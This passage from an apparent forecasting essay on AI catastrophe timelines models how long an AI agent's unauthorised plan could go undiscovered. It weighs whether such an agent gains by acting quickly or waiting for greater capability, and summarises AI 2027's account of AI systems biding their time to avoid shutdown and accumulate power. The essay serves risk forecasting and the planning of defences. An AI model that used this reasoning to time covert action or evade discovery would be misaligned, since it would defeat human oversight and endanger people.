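Real incidents give a rough idea of how long discovery can take. AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Also in 2026, a security incident involving a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, took about two months to come to light. In the XZ Utils case, Freund found the harmful code after 35 days.

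If the typical delay were two months, the risk of discovery would be about 8% a week, and only 12% of plans would go undiscovered for 26 weeks. But a list of known incidents makes discovery look faster than it is, because it leaves out those that nobody has found. An intrusion that began in July 2026 could appear on a list made that November only if somebody found it within about four months. Three cases are also far too few for an average. All three delays run from an unauthorised act to its discovery, so they provide little evidence about the risk during a wait before any such act.

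A plan can also fail because circumstances change, even if nobody discovers it. In November 2026, a new licensing rule stopped deliveries of Nvidia's servers to waiting customers in South-East Asia who had done nothing wrong. Similarly, a company might, during routine maintenance, fix a software flaw that the plan depends on, or it might start requiring a second signature on large payments.

Defenders' AI systems also improve during the wait. If time horizons double every four months, those of the best systems grow by a factor of 2.8 in 26 weeks and 64 in two years. A plan that would have worked against the defences in place when it began may face much stronger ones by the time it is ready. How much stronger depends on whether defenders use the newer systems, which many organisations are slow to do.

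The agent itself may not last as long as its plan. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the median time a model stays at the top is about seven weeks. A 26-week plan takes nearly four times as long, and a two-year plan about 15 times as long.

A model may stay in use after it loses first place, because the new leader may belong to another company and operators often keep older models running for customers who rely on them. Seven weeks therefore measures how quickly models are overtaken, and the time until replacement is probably longer. After a replacement, a plan in progress continues only if the new model has information about it and is inclined to carry it on. A new version from the same developer might share the old one's tendencies, but it might also ignore the plan or report it to the operator.

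### Haste or patience

Whether a system facing these risks should act as soon as it can depends on what it would gain by waiting. Suppose it could spend 26 weeks testing its plan at a risk of 2% a week. The test would have to raise the plan's chance of working by a factor of about 1.7, for example from 40% to 68%, to make up for the added risk. If the chance was already above 59%, even a test that guaranteed success wouldn't justify waiting.

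Waiting for greater ability can be more worthwhile. The next table uses the earlier example of a task with 40 hours of work and a system with a 16-hour horizon. The horizon is assumed to double every four months, either because the system improves or because a newer one takes over the same plan.

| Months before starting | Time horizon | Chance of completing the work | Chance of surviving the wait | Overall chance |
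|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 18% | 100% | 18% |
| 4 | 32 hours | 42% | 70% | 30% |
| 8 | 64 hours | 65% | 50% | 32% |
| 12 | 128 hours | 81% | 35% | 28% |

The best time to start is after seven or eight months, when the chance of success is almost double the initial chance. At a risk of 5% a week, the system would gain almost nothing by waiting. A system that expected its successor to have different goals would also have a reason to act early, because the later rows of the table apply only if the plan survives the change of model.

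A hasty agent would make its first attempts sooner, but each would be less likely to succeed. People might then see some attempts fail before one succeeds and strengthen their defences, as long as the failures were small enough to learn from. A patient agent would give fewer such warnings, though people would have more time to find or replace it.

No one knows which of these to expect. The calculation assumes that a system can estimate b, but neither researchers nor AI systems have good data on it. A system might wait too long if it underestimated the risk, or act before it was ready if it overestimated it. Current agents also often misjudge how long their own work will take, and in AgentTime most of their forecasts were too high.

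## How waiting changes the forecast date

A forecast that allows for waiting needs two dates. The capability date comes from the earlier formula for time horizons:

capability date = today + D × log₂(L / h)

D is the doubling time, L is the indivisible task length, and h is the current time horizon. The completion date adds the waiting that remains:

completion date = capability date + R

R is the time that waits on the critical path will still take once an AI system can do the hardest work. "Today" must be the date of the horizon measurement, which is May 2026 for the 16-hour horizon. Strictly speaking, R should also include the active work, but a system working around the clock would finish a working month in a week.

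Some waits are already part of D. AI companies have to wait for experiments and training runs before they have a better system, and the measured trend includes those delays, which can be large. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI company with the equivalent of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed. They guess that its algorithms would improve only four times faster than without AI, because of bottlenecks and because extra programming helps less and less. A forecaster who took D from the measured trend and then added the length of a training run to R would count that wait twice.

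Suppose a plan has an indivisible part of 167 hours and two years of waiting. Horizons must double 3.4 times to grow from 16 hours to 167.

| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Capability date | 14 months (July 2027) | 24 months (May 2028) |
| Completion date, all the waiting still to come | 38 months (July 2029) | 48 months (May 2030) |
| Completion date, half the waiting done beforehand | 26 months (July 2028) | 36 months (May 2029) |
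| Single date, if the plan counts as a 4,000-hour task | 32 months (January 2029) | 56 months (January 2031) |

### What goes wrong when a wait counts as task length

The bottom row of the table comes from treating the whole plan as a 4,000-hour task, since two working years are 4,000 hours, and using only the capability formula. The resulting date is about six months too early on the faster trend and eight months too late on the slower one.

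The shortcut replaces the two-year wait with the time it takes for horizons to grow from 167 hours to 4,000. That growth requires 4.6 doublings, which take 18 months if each doubling takes four months and 32 months if each takes seven. Neither figure measures the wait itself, which might be for a medical trial or a grid connection.

If AI progress doubled in speed, horizons would double every two months instead of every four. The capability date would be 7 months away instead of 14. The completion date would be 31 months away instead of 38, because the two-year trial would still take two years. The shortcut, however, would also halve the part of its forecast that stands for waiting, from 18 months to 9, so its whole forecast would fall from 32 months to 16.

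The shortcut gives the right completion date only if horizons double every 5.2 months, because 4.6 doublings then happen to take 24 months. With a shorter doubling time it is too early, and with a longer one it is too late. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), some forecasters lowered their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. The shortcut would be about a month too late at 5.5 months, but too early at either of the new estimates.

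Even at 5.2 months, the shortcut gives the wrong capability date. A forecaster who used it would think that the first AI system able to carry out the plan was 42 months away, when one could start after 18 months.

The error also depends on how long the wait is. In the next table, the task is still 167 hours and each month of waiting counts as a working month.

| Real wait | Delay under the shortcut, doubling every 4 months | Delay under the shortcut, doubling every 7 months |
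|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| 6 months | 10 months | 18 months |
| 2 years | 18 months | 32 months |
| 5 years | 24 months | 41 months |
| 10 years | 28 months | 48 months |

The shortcut overstates most short waits and understates long ones. It switches from overstating to understating at 16 months on the faster trend and at about three years on the slower one. Extending a wait from two years to ten delays a real plan by eight years, but the shortcut adds only nine months on the faster trend.

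The same wait also adds less to the forecast when the rest of the task is longer, even though a permit that takes two years to get takes two years in either case. Adding 4,000 hours of waiting to a 40-hour task makes it 101 times as long, which adds 27 months to the forecast at a four-month doubling time. Adding the same wait to a 2,000-hour task only triples its length, which adds six months.

If AI progress keeps accelerating, counting waiting time as working hours gives absurd results. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. All future doublings, however many, would then take less than 40 months in total. A plan with a hundred-year wait, counted as 200,000 working hours, would seem to finish in about 30 months.

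Forecasters can avoid this by setting a minimum duration that doesn't depend on AI progress. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project does so in his forecast of how long AI will take to go from automating programming to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. In a quarter of his simulations, he sets the minimum at six months to allow for sequential steps in AI research that his model may have missed.

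### How much each input matters

The figures below are in months from May 2026. The first figure in each cell assumes a four-month doubling time, and the second assumes a seven-month one.

| Indivisible task length | Capability date | Completion, 6 months of waiting left | Completion, 2 years left | Completion, 5 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 5 or 9 | 11 or 15 | 29 or 33 | 65 or 69 |
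| 167 hours | 14 or 24 | 20 or 30 | 38 or 48 | 74 or 84 |
| 2,000 hours | 28 or 49 | 34 or 55 | 52 or 73 | 88 or 109 |

For the 167-hour task, the faster trend saves ten months regardless of how much waiting is left. Those ten months are a third of the total time when six months of waiting are left, but only an eighth when five years are left. People who disagree about the speed of AI progress may therefore agree fairly closely on when a plan with long waits could finish.

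Misjudging the wait usually shifts the forecast date more than misjudging the length of the task. If the task is twice as long as the forecaster thought, both dates move later by one doubling time, which is four or seven months. If a two-year wait turns out to last four years, the completion date moves later by two years.

The doubling time may also be changing. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its main estimate, quoted in the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

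It is unclear how this affects D. If growth in horizons sped up by the same factor, a seven-month doubling time would become 3.7 months, so the recent four-month estimates may already include the acceleration. If they don't, the doubling time could now be about two months. For the 167-hour task with a two-year wait, the capability date would be 12 months away and the completion date 36 months away if the estimates already include the acceleration, or 7 and 31 months away if they don't.

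KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the estimate covers "well specified tasks". The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

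Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. If she is right, waiting would take up nearly all the time before a catastrophe with long waits, and a forecaster could learn very little about that waiting from METR's horizons.

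### Waits that begin early or get shorter

R counts only the waiting that remains after the capability date. Suppose a company began a two-year data centre project in May 2026, and the plan needs nothing else that takes long. On the faster trend, an AI system can do the work after 14 months and must wait another 10 for the data centre. On the slower trend, it can do the work after 24 months, just as the data centre opens. The plan could finish after 24 months in both cases, because the completion date is the later of the capability date and the data centre's opening date.

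In this situation, slowing AI development may not delay the plan. If every AI company stopped improving its systems for six months, the capability date on the faster trend would move from month 14 to month 20, but the data centre would still not open until month 24. The pause would delay completion only if it lasted more than ten months or also stopped the construction.

Other waits can't start early. An AI system can't test its own design before it has one, and people can't build up a record of experience with a system that doesn't exist yet. For plans that depend on such waits, the whole wait comes after the capability date, so every month of delay in AI progress delays completion by a month.

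Waits may also shrink as companies and governments automate their work. If everything that causes a wait sped up steadily from the capability date, doubling its pace each year, a two-year wait would take 15 months.

If half of that wait is a year that can't be shortened, as with the follow-up period in a vaccine trial, the whole wait takes 17 months when the fixed year comes first and 21 months when it comes last. Its total length is shorter in the first case because the other half then takes place in a faster economy.

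This calculation also uses a logarithm, but here the quantity that doubles is the speed of suppliers, offices and laboratories. Estimating that speed requires separate evidence, and the one-year doubling time is only an assumption.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

How quickly waits shrink depends on how soon people put AI to work. A 2023 draft report on AI takeoff distinguishes capability takeoff, which is how fast AI's abilities improve around human level, from impact takeoff, which is how fast AI changes some part of the world.

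The report measured capability takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them, whether or not anyone actually used it. Assuming that such AI arrives by 2100, the author gave a 25% chance that takeoff takes less than one year, 50% that it takes less than three, and 80% that it takes less than ten.

The author weakly expected impact to take longer if AI systems do what people want. Capability takeoff might last about three years, but going from using AI for 20% of tasks to more than 95% might take about ten. New technologies have usually taken decades to affect economic growth. Workers and companies that expect to lose out will try to block the change, and people will be wary of leaving decisions to machines even with good evidence that the machines are safe.

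There are reasons to expect faster change. Very capable AI systems could help regulators decide more quickly. Companies might also keep their best systems for research at first, then release much more powerful ones all at once. The author expected few delays within AI research, where companies have strong reasons to use new systems immediately.

The author expected impact takeoff to be the faster of the two for AI systems with goals of their own. People's decisions about where to use AI would limit its effects at first, but the effects could grow very suddenly once the systems realised that they could take power and no longer had to respect those decisions.

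So the slow spread of earlier technologies is weak evidence about R in a catastrophe scenario. The argument for a sudden jump is most convincing for waits that depend on permission or habit. It is much less convincing for experiments and factories, because even an AI system that ignores regulators has to wait for physical processes, such as concrete setting.

The economy may also give little warning. The author put a 15% chance on AI having an economic impact of less than $3 trillion a year when it first becomes able to disempower humanity. An impact of $3 trillion a year would correspond to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks.

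### The timetable in AI 2027

*AI 2027* gives dates for both AI abilities and their effects. The dates used here are from the version of its story that ends in catastrophe.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI can do the best programmers' work in AI research, faster and cheaply |
| August 2027 | AI can do all the cognitive work of AI research |
| September and October 2027 | Researchers find signs that the latest system is working against them, but a committee lets the company keep using it |
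| December 2027 | Superintelligence arrives |
| 2028 | The company releases the system to the public, and AI directs the building of new factories |
| End of 2028 | The factories make a million robots a month |
| 2029 | The United States and China replace their systems with a joint successor |
| Mid-2030 | The successor kills nearly everyone |

About 30 months pass between superintelligence and the catastrophe, and during that time people supply most of what the AI systems need. Company leaders and officials give the systems more authority because their advice is so good. Investors put trillions of dollars into new factories, governments waive regulations, and workers build the factories while the AI instructs them through phones and smart glasses. Several kinds of wait overlap, and many are short because people want what the AI offers.

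The AI systems also choose to wait. In December 2027, the newest one could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it gains influence through ordinary politics instead. Its successor waits "unusually long (by human standards)" because gathering more power can improve its chances. A system less concerned with certainty might have acted sooner, so the 30 months are not a minimum.

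The scenario's industrial timetable is very fast, going from superintelligence to producing a million robots a month in about a year. Lee expects that robots able to replace people at scale will take decades. The scenario's authors based their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, and warn that later dates are much less certain. They think progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than they describe.

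### How the forecasts have held up

The AI Futures Project has compared its AI 2027 scenario with events several times. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measures such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project moved that period to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

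Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised the 65% to about 75% in a note added in July. An August update from the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. At 75%, AI that a company would prefer to all its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027.

Then METR published its study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right, AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They had thought a speed-up this large was very unlikely by November, and all of them now think that AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that timelines should be shorter, but he puts the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 below 50%.

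The August and November forecasts both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. They estimate when AI could reach a given level, so a forecaster who expects a pause has to add that delay.

These grades mostly concern the capability date. Nearly all the waiting in *AI 2027* happens from 2028 onwards, which nobody can grade yet. The early evidence about the outside world is mixed. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule in the February grading, which suggests that the authors had a realistic idea of how fast companies can get hardware. But they expected China to start merging its AI projects in mid-2026, and in August they counted this as a miss. Much of the later timetable also depends on governments acting quickly.

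A grade for AI progress should adjust only the part of the timetable that depends on AI research. The scenario came out in April 2025, 32 months before its superintelligence arrives. At 75% of the predicted pace, those 32 months become 43, and superintelligence arrives in November 2028. If the 30 months from superintelligence to the catastrophe take as long as in the scenario, the catastrophe comes in May 2031. Stretching the whole timetable would put it in March 2032, but slower AI research is no reason to expect factories to take longer to build.

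### What each date is useful for

The capability date is the deadline for safeguards on the AI systems themselves, such as monitoring them and limiting what they can access. This deadline applies to the developer's internal systems, which may be ready months before the public can use them. The completion date matters more for defences against the harm.

Suppose a defence takes three years to build. If horizons double every four months, the plan with a 167-hour task and a two-year wait could finish in July 2029, so work on the defence has to start by July 2026. On the slower trend, it has to start by May 2027. Both dates are a year before the capability date, so a government that waits for proof that AI systems are capable of the plan will finish the defence too late.

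Warning time runs from the first sign that people could recognise to the last moment when they could still stop the plan, and neither date measures it. A forecast can have a long wait and almost no warning time. In *AI 2027*, researchers find evidence against the system in September 2027, and December is probably the last month when people could keep control. That leaves about three months to act, although the catastrophe is almost three years away.

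Mowshowitz therefore separates several dates that people often call by the same name, including when AI gains some ability, when it affects the physical world, when people can no longer change the outcome, when AI is visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. He reports that Lifland fears humanity could lose control within 3 to 12 months, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Such forecasts don't contradict a completion date in 2029, because people could lose control long before the plan is finished. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use "losing control" to mean extinction, while others use it to mean a gradual loss of influence.

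A long wait helps people only if somebody notices the danger and is willing to act. In *AI 2027*, the committee sees the researchers' evidence and still votes 6–4 to keep using the system, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. After that, waiting helps the AI, because each week without an incident makes people more confident that it is safe, and they give it more factories and authority.

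A high risk of failure during the wait does not make people safe if there are many attempts. A plan with a 2% risk of failure each week has a 12% chance of surviving two years. With ten such plans running independently, the chance that at least one survives is 73%. Discovering one plan would probably help people find the others, but only if they understood what they had discovered.
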